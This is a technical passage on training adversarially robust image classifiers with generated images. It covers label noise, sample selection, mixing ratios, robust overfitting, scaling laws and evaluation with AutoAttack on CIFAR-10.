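Nobody attacks the labeller, so it needs clean accuracy but not robustness. Gowal and colleagues measured how much that accuracy matters by training classifiers on the same million DDPM samples with labels from different labellers. The table gives the classifiers' robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Classifier | No generated images | Labeller 74.47% accurate | Labeller 95.68% accurate |
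|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

The weaker labeller made about six times as many errors, yet its labels kept 59% of the gain for the smaller network and 42% for the larger one. Perhaps the larger network lost more because it can fit more of the wrong labels. Both networks still beat 57.14%, the best earlier result without extra data.

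### Label noise in experiments and in theory

Uesato and colleagues controlled the errors more closely. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and used the first half to train labellers. In the second half, they kept the labels of 4,000 images and treated the other 16,000 as unlabeled. To introduce random errors, they replaced the true label with another class chosen at random. To introduce realistic errors, they trained labellers on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%.

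Robust accuracy changed little across realistic error rates from 7% to 23% and random error rates up to 20%. Even with about half the labels wrong, training beat the best method without unlabeled images by 8.0 points with random errors and 6.3 points with realistic ones. The smaller lead with realistic errors fits the idea that systematic mistakes do not average out.

A theorem seems to point the other way. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that a classifier which fits every label in a noisy training set becomes vulnerable to attack once the set is large enough. Let η be the share of labels flipped at random, ρ the perturbation budget, and C a region that contains a share μ(C) of all inputs. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C. If the number of training examples m satisfies

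$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk is at least μ(C)/4.

The proof uses balls of radius ρ/2 that contain many inputs. With enough examples, each such ball also contains at least one mislabelled example, and the classifier reproduces that example's wrong label. Any two points in the ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move every other input in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

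In one dimension, this takes few examples. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ρ is 0.1, ten balls cover the inputs. With 5% wrong labels and δ = 1%, about 12,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 25%. On a square, under an ℓ∞ budget, the same guarantee takes about 160,000. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it takes roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at ρ = 0.2. They also prove that no general theorem can do much better, because on a high-dimensional sphere some classifiers fit exponentially many noisy examples and remain robust.

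The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a few million generated images. But real networks become more vulnerable when they fit noisy labels, even with only 50,000 MNIST training images. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to the kinds of functions that networks tend to learn.

Three differences help to reconcile this with the results of Uesato and colleagues:

- **Fitting.** The harm comes from fitting the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal cite evidence from Zhu and colleagues that adversarial training does not memorise label noise. Large generated sets should make memorisation harder still, since Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy fell as they added samples. On small sets this protection is weaker, because adversarial training with fixed pseudo-labels can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images.
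- **The kind of error.** Random flips put isolated wrong labels among correct ones. A labeller tends to give similar images the same label, right or wrong. A classifier trained on its labels can be stable and wrong over a whole region, which lowers clean accuracy without creating new weak points nearby.
- **The images affected.** Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct labels, while the same rate of random errors did more damage. The annotators' mistakes fell mostly on unusual images, which have few neighbours to endanger.

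### When labels are scarce

A labeller trained on few labels is weaker, but results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is not the main problem. They kept between 1% and 100% of the labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 50,000 images selected from the 500,000 that Carmon and colleagues had collected. They trained one labeller on the available labels, adding self-supervised training on some of the unlabeled images when labels were few. The other labeller was CLIP, a public model trained on a very large set of internet images and text. They measured robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.031, about 8/255.

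| Labelled images | Accuracy of own labeller | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of CLIP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.8% | 39.8% | 86.8% | 40.5% |
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 87.0% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.7% |
| 50,000 | 90.5% | 58.2% | 86.8% | 57.4% |

Ghosh and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the quality of the labeller significantly affects the final classifier. CLIP was equally accurate in every row, but robust accuracy with its labels fell by 17 points as the labelled set shrank. With 500 labels, replacing the weaker labeller with CLIP raised labelling accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by 0.7. Most of the loss in robust accuracy seems to come from having fewer real images of the right kind.

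Real images without labels are therefore worth keeping. An unconditional generator can train on them too, so a shortage of labels need not weaken it. If the images themselves are scarce, the generator gets worse as well, and a confidence threshold like that of Hong and colleagues matters more.

Uesato and colleagues trained classifiers with few labels and imperfect additional images, though these images were collected rather than generated. With 4,000 labels, adding 32,000 collected images gave 48.6% robust accuracy, compared with 54.1% for the same number of CIFAR-10 images. The collected images still improved robust accuracy by 16.2 points over TRADES on the labelled images alone. However, they were selected using a classifier pretrained on CIFAR-10, so the selection may have relied on more than the 4,000 labels.

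### Keeping the most confident samples

The usual filter keeps the samples that the labeller classifies most confidently. Gowal and colleagues drew five million images each from BigGAN and VDVAE, scored them with the labeller and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images per class. They balanced the classes in the DDPM samples but did not filter them by confidence.

Wang and colleagues applied a similar rule to samples from EDM. For each set of one million CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, they generated five million and kept the top-scoring 20% of each class. Here the filter should also remove mislabelled images, because an image that does not resemble its requested class should score poorly. They did not filter their larger sets, or those for SVHN and TinyImageNet.

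Filtering can improve the images but reduce their variety. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it improved the FID of the VDVAE samples from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened that of the BigGAN samples from 11.07 to 13.78. VDVAE produced many poor images that were worth removing, whereas the filter may have removed mostly unusual but useful images from the BigGAN samples. Good diffusion samples do not seem to need filtering. Five million unfiltered EDM images gave 64.05% robust accuracy and one million filtered ones gave 63.35%, although the larger number of images may account for the gain.

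### Keeping samples near the boundary

Ghosh and colleagues take the opposite approach and favour samples about which the labeller is uncertain. An attacker can most easily change the prediction for an input near the boundary between two classes, so such inputs should teach a robust classifier more. Attacking every sample would find them but cost too much. Ghosh and colleagues compare three cheaper methods:

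- **Low confidence.** Sort the samples by the labeller's confidence and take the lowest. This is fast, but networks are often overconfident, and the lowest scores may belong to noisy outliers.
- **k-means.** Take each sample's features from the labeller's last layer before the output and group them into k clusters. Measure the distances d₁ and d₂ from the sample to the two nearest cluster centres, and choose the samples with the smallest d₂ − d₁.
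- **Gaussian mixture.** Fit k Gaussian distributions to the same features. For each sample, compute the probability that it belongs to each of them, and choose the samples whose two highest probabilities are closest.

A sample at distances 3.0 and 3.2 from its two nearest centres has a gap of 0.2, so k-means selection ranks it above one at distances 1.0 and 4.0. Points equally far from two centres form a flat surface halfway between them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this suits neural networks, whose last layer also separates classes with flat surfaces. K-means does not use labels, so the method assumes that the clusters roughly match the classes.

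All three methods take a fixed share of the kept samples from near the boundary and draw the rest at random from the remaining samples, because training on boundary samples alone leads to overfitting. When Ghosh and colleagues kept 200,000 of a million CIFAR-10 samples, the best boundary share was 40%, or 80,000 images. When they kept 10% of the extra SVHN images, the best share was 60%. The more extra data they kept, the smaller the best boundary share tended to be.

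The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for selections from a million DDPM samples. The budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on SVHN.

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Low confidence | Gaussian mixture | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 49.6% | 50.7% | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN, 10% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
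| SVHN, 20% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 75.3% |

Using all the samples gave 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on SVHN, and using none gave 49.2% and 68.3%. Ghosh and colleagues report nearly identical robustness with five to ten times less extra data. On SVHN, a tenfold reduction lowered robustness by only 0.4 points, but on CIFAR-10 a fivefold reduction lowered it by 1.2 points and a tenfold one by 2.6. Careful selection helped a smaller network, ResNet-18, less. With 20% of the collected images, k-means beat random choice by only 0.9 points under PGD. Ghosh and colleagues also tried k-means selection on chest X-rays.

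### Generating boundary samples directly

Selection still requires generating the full set first. At about 71 images a second on one GPU, a million images take 3.9 hours and 100 million take 16 days. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the DDPM to produce more boundary samples:

1. Cluster the labeller's features for the real training images.
2. Add noise to a real image, apply one denoising step and compute the gap d₂ − d₁ for the result.
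3. Update the DDPM to reduce its usual denoising loss plus a weight times a penalty on this gap.
4. After 10 to 20 epochs, draw the boundary share from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the original one.

The best weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. Longer fine-tuning made the images worse and less varied. Versions based on low confidence or a Gaussian mixture use the corresponding score instead of the gap. The k-means version again did best. With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, it reached 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as selection.

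Guided generation also uses the labeller's own features to steer images towards uncertain regions. This is more like searching for the labeller's mistakes than ordinary sampling is, so the pseudo-labels of these images are worth checking more carefully.

### Where the time savings come from

On CIFAR-10, the full procedure took 61.0 hours. K-means selection took 19.1 hours and guided generation took 15.7, so both were about three to four times faster. These totals include generating the images but not the 55 minutes for training the labeller, which every version needs.

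Most of the saving comes from training for fewer epochs. Ghosh and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of the set's size, so using a smaller set does not shorten an epoch. They trained for 400 epochs on the full set and 100 on the selected subsets. Stopping training on the full set at epoch 100 gave 55.9%, 1.3 points less than k-means selection. With collected images, early stopping alone did almost as well as k-means selection (57.6% against 57.8%).

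The full set also did better when the learning rate followed a cosine curve instead of dropping in steps. With that schedule, 400 epochs on all the DDPM samples gave 59.9%, which is 2.7 points higher than the result from selecting 20% of them.

### Confident or uncertain samples?

A labeller may be uncertain about an image because the image is malformed, because it belongs to none of the classes, or because it realistically shows something between two classes. Confidence filters remove all three kinds of image, whereas boundary selection is meant to select the third kind but may also include the other two.

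A confidence filter makes sense when many candidates are bad, as with a weak generator or images from a web search. Boundary selection suits a good generator and an accurate labeller when computing time is short. The two can also be used in sequence. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, chose the least certain of their collected images, which had already passed Carmon and colleagues' filter and so were fairly clean. With good samples and enough computing time, keeping everything is simplest.

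Pseudo-labels are least reliable near the boundary, but including randomly chosen samples limits the damage. If boundary samples made up 40% of the set and half of their labels were wrong, those wrong labels would affect 20% of the set. Robust accuracy began to fall at about that level of label noise in tests by Uesato and colleagues. On SVHN, where the extra images have true labels, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no difference between using those and using pseudo-labels. With 10% of the images selected by k-means, robust accuracy under PGD was 86.3% with either kind of label.

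### Signs of bad labels

Robust accuracy can hide labelling problems because it responds to them so weakly. Several cheap checks are more sensitive:

- **Skewed class counts.** The pseudo-label counts that reveal gaps in a generator's coverage can also reveal a biased labeller. Looking at some of the images in an overfull class usually shows which of the two is at fault.
- **Disagreement with the requested class.** Run a labeller on class-conditional samples too. On CIFAR-10, a good labeller should disagree with about 4% of correct labels. A much higher rate in one class calls for a closer look.
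- **Errors in a hand-checked sample.** Two hundred random images from a suspect class are enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.
- **Falling clean accuracy in particular classes.** Compare classifiers trained with and without the generated images on held-out real images, class by class. If accuracy on cats falls while more cats are classified as dogs, check the samples labelled "dog" for cats. The overall average can rise even as one class gets worse.
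- **Poor results from standard training.** Train a small standard classifier on the generated samples alone and test it on held-out real images. Standard training is much more sensitive to systematic label errors, so weak classes show up sooner. Poor images can cause the same symptom, so inspect the samples before blaming the labeller.

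## Setting the number of samples, the mixture and the length of training

A researcher has to choose the share of real images in each batch, the number of generated images and the length of training. Long training helps much more when there are plenty of generated images. Published comparisons often change both the number of generated images and the length of training at once.

An epoch on CIFAR is again 50,000 images, real and generated together, so 400 epochs use 20 million.

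### The mixing ratio

The mixing ratio α determines how often the network trains on each real image. With α = 0.3, a million generated images and 400 epochs of training, the network trains on each real image 120 times and each generated image 14 times.

Gowal and colleagues tried a range of ratios of real to generated images for each of their generators. The crude Gaussian samples worked best with 80% real images. Training on DDPM samples alone beat training on real images alone by four points, and mixing in real images added another 2.3.

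Real images are always realistic and correctly labelled, so mixing in more of them (a higher α) makes the average training image more realistic and its label more reliable, as a better generator and labeller would. But these images are repeats, so they add no information about the space between them. If the generator is poor, training requires many real images to make up for the unrealistic samples. A good generator produces realistic images that are also new, so repeating the real ones as often is wasteful.

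The shares that researchers have used fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Generated images | Share of real images | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian fit, 1 million | 80% | Gowal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM, 1 million | 30% | Wang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM, more than 1 million | 20% | Wang and colleagues |
| SVHN | DDPM, 1 million | 40% | Gowal and colleagues |
| SVHN | EDM, 1 million or 50 million | 20% | Wang and colleagues |
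| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet, 1 million | 40% | Wang and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on all of ImageNet, 1 million | 20% | Wang and colleagues |

The two TinyImageNet rows are the closest comparison, since only the generator's training data differs. The share of real images is half as large in the row with the better-trained generator.

The exact share of real images matters little near the best value. Wang and colleagues compared 20% and 30% real images at three training lengths, using five million EDM samples. Robust accuracy was higher with 20% each time, but by at most 0.2 points. Repeated runs of a similar setup varied by ±0.12 points, so a coarse search is enough.

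### Adjusting the weight during training

Even a coarse search takes a long training run for each ratio. Xing and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts the balance within a single run. It changes the weight w of each generated image in the loss, and leaves the composition of the batches alone:

$$\frac{1}{n_1+w\,n_2}\Big(\sum_{\text{real}}\ell\;+\;w\sum_{\text{generated}}\ell\Big)$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real and generated images, and ℓ is the loss on an attacked image. At w = 1 every image counts equally, so with 50,000 real images and a million generated ones, the real images get less than 5% of the total weight. A w of about 0.12 raises their share to 30%.

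The ideal w would minimise the error that comes from the generated inputs, but nobody can measure that error directly. Xing and colleagues use a substitute based on the losses that training computes anyway. Let s = wn₂/(n₁ + wn₂) be the generated images' share of the total weight. The substitute is then

$$\varphi = c\,b^2s^2+\frac{v_1(1-s)^2}{n_1}+\frac{v_2\,s^2}{n_2}$$

where b is the difference between the average losses on generated and real images, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the loss on real and generated images, and c is a constant to be tuned. (The paper writes this in terms of w and prints v₁ in the last term, apparently by mistake.) The first term is the bias from a generator that differs from the true distribution. The other two are the random error from having a limited number of images.

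Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of weight for the real images:

$$\alpha^*=1-s^*=\frac{c\,b^2+v_2/n_2}{c\,b^2+v_1/n_1+v_2/n_2}$$

With 50,000 real images, a million generated ones, variances of 1 and no bias, α* is 4.8%, which weights every image equally. If cb² is 0.000008, α* rises to 31%, and if cb² is 0.00008, it rises to 80%. These bias values are invented, but they show that generator quality alone can move the best ratio across the range in the table. With cb² at 0.000008, even an unlimited number of generated samples would lower α* only from 31% to 29%.

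The algorithm runs alongside ordinary adversarial training:

1. Start from an initial w and train on batches that contain both kinds of image.
2. In each batch, compute the mean and variance of the attacked loss separately for real and generated images. Add them to running totals in which older batches count for less.
3. After a fixed number of batches, change w in the direction that lowers φ.
4. Stop adjusting w after the first 20% of training, to limit overfitting, and keep it fixed from then on.

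Xing and colleagues tested this on the task of telling airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled images. Half of the extra images showed airplanes or cars, and half came from the other eight classes, to imitate a generator that is only partly good. The table gives robust accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Extra images | Equal weights (w = 1) | Algorithm | Best fixed w |
|---|---|---|---|
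| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The algorithm matched the best fixed weight at every size. With equal weights, going from 200 to 2,000 extra images appeared to lower accuracy, although the runs varied a lot. With a suitable weight, more images always helped, and Xing and colleagues prove the same for their linear models. Their proof starts by holding wn₂, the total weight of the generated images, constant as n₂ grows, so the bias stays the same while the random error shrinks. A fixed mixing ratio has the same effect.

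The method saves tuning time, because differences between fixed weights became visible only after about 75% of training. However, the constant c still has to be tuned, which took a few epochs. The extra images in this test were real photographs rather than generated ones. Equal weighting is also a weak baseline, because most researchers already use a fixed mixing ratio.

### Robust overfitting

Standard training can usually continue for a long time without harming test accuracy, but adversarial training on a small dataset can't. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented the problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Training looks normal until the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Robust error on test images then falls briefly before rising as training continues. The same happened with TRADES and with faster training that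 uses one-step attacks. Smoother learning rate schedules did not solve the problem, since the best result under each was worse than under the stepped schedule.

The usual remedy is early stopping. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and keep the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Without generated images, their WRN-28-10 peaked at epoch 91 of 400. By the end, its robust accuracy on training images was nearly 60 points higher than on test images.

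Adding generated images delays the peak and eventually removes the decline. The table gives results under AutoAttack for 400 epochs of training with 30% real images. "Best" means the weights that early stopping would keep.

| Generated images | Average times each is seen | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
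| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Researchers still debate the cause of robust overfitting, but judging by the repetition counts, fresh samples may help because the network sees each image fewer times. When an image is repeated hundreds of times, the network can lower its loss by fitting details specific to that image and others very close to it, which doesn't help with new images. When most images are new, only changes that also work on other images keep lowering the loss. This explanation is consistent with the drop in training accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw as they added samples.

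Repeating the real images seems harmless as long as they are a minority of the training data. In Wang and colleagues' longest run, with 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, the network trained on each real image 480 times, and its last epoch was almost as good as its best. The run without generated images overfitted badly, although it used each real image only 400 times.

The new samples also have to be varied, as the robust overfitting with BigGAN samples showed. Early stopping makes little difference with good diffusion samples, but it adds little work and protects against a bad generated set.

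### More samples or longer training?

Two well-known results that pair more samples with large gains also used longer training, so the gains may not come from more samples alone. Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 60.73% with one million DDPM samples and 400 epochs to 63.38% with 100 million samples and 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues went from 63.35% with one million EDM samples and 400 epochs to 67.31% with 20 million samples and 2,400 epochs.

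The gain of Gowal and colleagues can't be divided between the two causes, because they do not report the runs in between. Wang and colleagues do, so their gain of 3.96 points can be split into steps:

| Step | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million samples, 400 epochs, batches of 512, 30% real | 63.35% | – |
| Increase to 20 million samples | 64.27% | +0.92 |
| Change to batches of 2,048 and 20% real | 63.69% | −0.58 |
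| Increase to 2,400 epochs | 67.31% | +3.62 |

Most of the improvement came in the last step, when training became six times as long. But longer training helped more when there were more samples, so a million samples may not have been enough. Doubling the length from 400 to 800 epochs added 0.61 points with a million samples, 1.35 with five million and 1.97 with 20 million, although the batch size also doubled in the first two cases. Without generated images, the same doubling lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

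Generating more samples stops helping once each one appears only a few times in training. At 1,600 epochs, robust accuracy was 66.34% with five million samples, 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. Training used each sample about 13 times in the first case, three times in the second and once in the third. It therefore seems enough to generate a third as many images as training will draw.

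Longer training also brings smaller gains after a while. With 20 million samples, going from 400 to 1,600 epochs added about 3.5 points, and going from 1,600 to 2,400 added less than 0.2. The network's size may limit these gains. The much larger WRN-70-16 gained 5.2 points, from 65.54% to 70.69%, when the samples increased from 1 million to 50 million and the epochs from 400 to 2,000. A WRN-28-10 gained 3.8 points with the same increase in samples and an increase from 400 to 1,600 epochs.

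Vision transformers show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues list 66.41% for a ViT-B/2 trained on 20 million samples for 500 epochs, and 71.31% with 50 million samples and 2,000 epochs. The number of samples and the length of training again both increased, but judging by the WideResNet results, the longer training probably accounts for most of the gain.

### Scaling laws

A larger network, more images and better images all improve robustness, but a fixed computing budget forces a choice between them. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many training runs to predict the loss from quantities like these. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fits them to adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

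They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on generated images at seven levels of quality, with FID from 35.54 down to 1.65. Five levels came from EDM with different numbers of denoising steps, and two from other diffusion-type generators. The training sets had between 5 million and 100 million images, except that three of the quality levels had at most 30 million. These runs used no real images, and with rare exceptions the network saw each generated image once. The number of samples and the length of training were therefore the same quantity, which avoids the confusion in the earlier comparisons. The project took more than 230 training runs in all.

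Their main formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{t}$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test set under a 40-step PGD attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants to be fitted. (The paper uses different letters for the exponents, but they would clash with α, β and ε as used here.) The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size and shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data and shrinks as D grows. The third remains however large N and D become, and it implies that robust accuracy can't exceed about 90% even with perfect images.

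FID affects the second and third terms. The fitted floor is 0.48 for a perfect generator and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, which implies that t is about 0.15. At an FID of 6.79, the floor would then be roughly 0.65, and more samples couldn't lower it.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula in two stages, first A, B, E, p and q to 40 runs with the best generator, then r and t to runs with three other image qualities. The fitted formula predicted the loss for two image qualities left out of the fit. It worked poorly for the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, so they built a second formula in which poor images stop helping sooner as D grows. The two formulas gave similar recommendations for good images.

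To use the law, one also needs the cost of training. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that the computer performs:

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N\,D$$

The usual rule for language models is 6ND, with D counted in tokens (pieces of text). Two things explain the difference. One is the attack, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive. In units of one forward pass through the network, the cost per image is:

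- **Finding the perturbation: 21 passes.** Each of the ten PGD steps takes a forward pass and a backward pass of about equal cost. One more forward pass gives the prediction on the unaltered image.
- **Computing the loss: 2 passes.** One is for the unaltered image and one for the attacked image.
- **Updating the weights: 4 passes.** Computing gradients for the weights as well as the activations costs about two forward passes, and there are two versions of each image.

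The total is 27, compared with 3 for standard training. The other reason is that a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image. One forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter (7,822 divided by 27), whereas a language model uses about two per parameter for each token.

For a fixed budget C, minimising the loss under this rule gives the best sizes:

$$N^*\propto C^{\,q/(p+q)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\,p/(p+q)}$$

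With good images, the fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so a budget ten times as large should go into a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. Adding images helps less when the images are bad. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same budget increase should go into a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images.

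By this standard, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. Wang and colleagues set the previous record of 70.69% with a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters and was trained on 100 million images. Under the law, the best choice for the same computation was a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained on about 340 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this network and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. After training, the smaller network also takes less than a third as much computation to run.

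The law predicts that a network half the recommended size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, by training on about 2.2 times as many images. This is worthwhile if many people will use the classifier, because a smaller network takes less computation to run.

Their best model, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%. The generated images came from three sets of 100 million, so many appeared more than once. They trained this and most of their other final models on one real image for every seven generated ones, a mixing ratio of 12.5%. One model trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%, which also beat the earlier record. The final stage of training therefore doesn't require real photographs, although the generators had learned from them.

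The laws were fitted to WideResNets on one dataset at one perturbation budget, so their constants may not carry over to other settings. The balance between data and network size may also depend on the kind of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models against visible changes such as geometric masks and image corruptions. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13.

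### A full recipe and its cost

Bartoldson and colleagues took over most of their settings from Wang and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the recipe is:

- **Attack:** ten PGD steps of size 2/255.
- **Loss:** TRADES with β = 5. In Wang and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points for β between 3 and 8.
- **Labels:** label smoothing of 0.1.
- **Mixture:** one real image to seven generated ones, or 256 real images in a batch of 2,048.
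- **Batch size:** 1,024 for up to 10 million samples and 2,048 for more.
- **Learning rate:** 0.3 for up to 10 million samples, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. A cosine curve lowers it smoothly during training.
- **Optimiser:** stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005.
- **Weight averaging:** a second copy of the weights, updated after each step to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights. This averages over roughly the last 200 steps and gives the final classifier.
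- **Image transformations:** random crops and horizontal flips. Wang and colleagues tried five more elaborate methods, including Cutout and CutMix, and none improved robust accuracy when they used generated images.

Suppose a WRN-28-10, with about 36.5 million parameters, trains on 120 million images. That is the length of Wang and colleagues' 2,400-epoch run. The cost is

$$7822\times(3.65\times10^{7})\times(1.2\times10^{8})\approx 3.4\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

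Standard training on the same images would take about a ninth of this. The network is also close to the recommended size. Scaling down from the WRN-82-8 with the exponents above gives an optimum of about 33 million parameters and 130 million images for this budget.

Wang and colleagues needed 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100 GPUs, so 2,400 epochs take 138 hours, or nearly six days. Generating 20 million images with 20 denoising steps takes another 44 hours on the same machine. Training on a selected subset of samples can shorten both stages but reduces robustness somewhat. The WRN-94-16 took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, at least about thirty times as many as this example. Its robust accuracy was 6.4 points higher than the 67.31% that Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached.

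## Testing whether robustness improved

A higher robust accuracy doesn't always mean that generated images made the classifier more robust. The attack may have been too weak, the new model may have trained for longer, one run may have been lucky, or the generator may have learned from test images. A sound test deals with each of these:

1. **Fix the budget.** Choose the norm and ε before training, such as ℓ∞ at 8/255, and use them for every model.
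2. **Train a fair baseline.** Use the same network, loss and training length without generated images. Keep the baseline's best epoch, chosen on validation images.
3. **Run AutoAttack** on the full test set.
4. **Add an attack adapted to the defence.**
5. **Repeat the training with new random seeds.**
6. **Check for leaks and try other perturbations.**

Because of robust overfitting, the measured improvement depends heavily on which baseline epoch is used for comparison. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, using a million generated images gave an improvement of 9.0 points over the baseline's best epoch and 18.2 points over its last.

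### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, because badly chosen attack settings had made many defences look stronger than they were. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the earlier ones:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
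- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes, with a different loss.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- **Square Attack** is a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 altered images.

An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the two together give 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this way of counting.

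Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. The drops were fairly small for the two models trained with collected images. Robust accuracy fell by 3.0 points for the model from Carmon and colleagues, and by only 0.3 for the one from Uesato and colleagues, because Uesato and colleagues had already used the MultiTargeted attack.

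### Adapting the attack to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so a defence can defeat it by accident. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using everything the attacker knows about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence whose developers had tested it only against existing attacks. Correcting one line of Sabre's code broke the defence.

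A classifier trained on generated images is an ordinary network at test time, so an adaptive attack can add little beyond more steps, restarts and target classes. When Gowal and colleagues added the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack, with ten restarts of 200 steps each, their best model's accuracy fell only from 66.11% to 66.10%. Adapting the attack matters more when a method also changes the network used at test time.

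### What size of difference counts

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 ten times without generated images and obtained a robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39%. If 0.39 is the standard deviation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.39, or 0.55 points. Two runs of the same method would differ by more than 1.1 points about one time in twenty. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce the 1.1 points to about half a point.

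By this standard, the 6.29-point gain from DDPM samples is clearly real. The 0.93-point gain from the crude Gaussian fit is less certain, especially because Gowal and colleagues picked the best of several mixing ratios.

The threshold depends on the setup. Huang and colleagues report a spread of ±0.20 points for their WideResNets with feature alignment when they used no generated images, ±0.04 with one million and ±0.03 with 20 million. A vision transformer with 50 million generated images varied by ±0.18.

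The test set adds uncertainty that more seeds can't remove. With 10,000 images, a robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Comparing two models on the same images reduces this uncertainty, since the models tend to fail on the same ones. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points.

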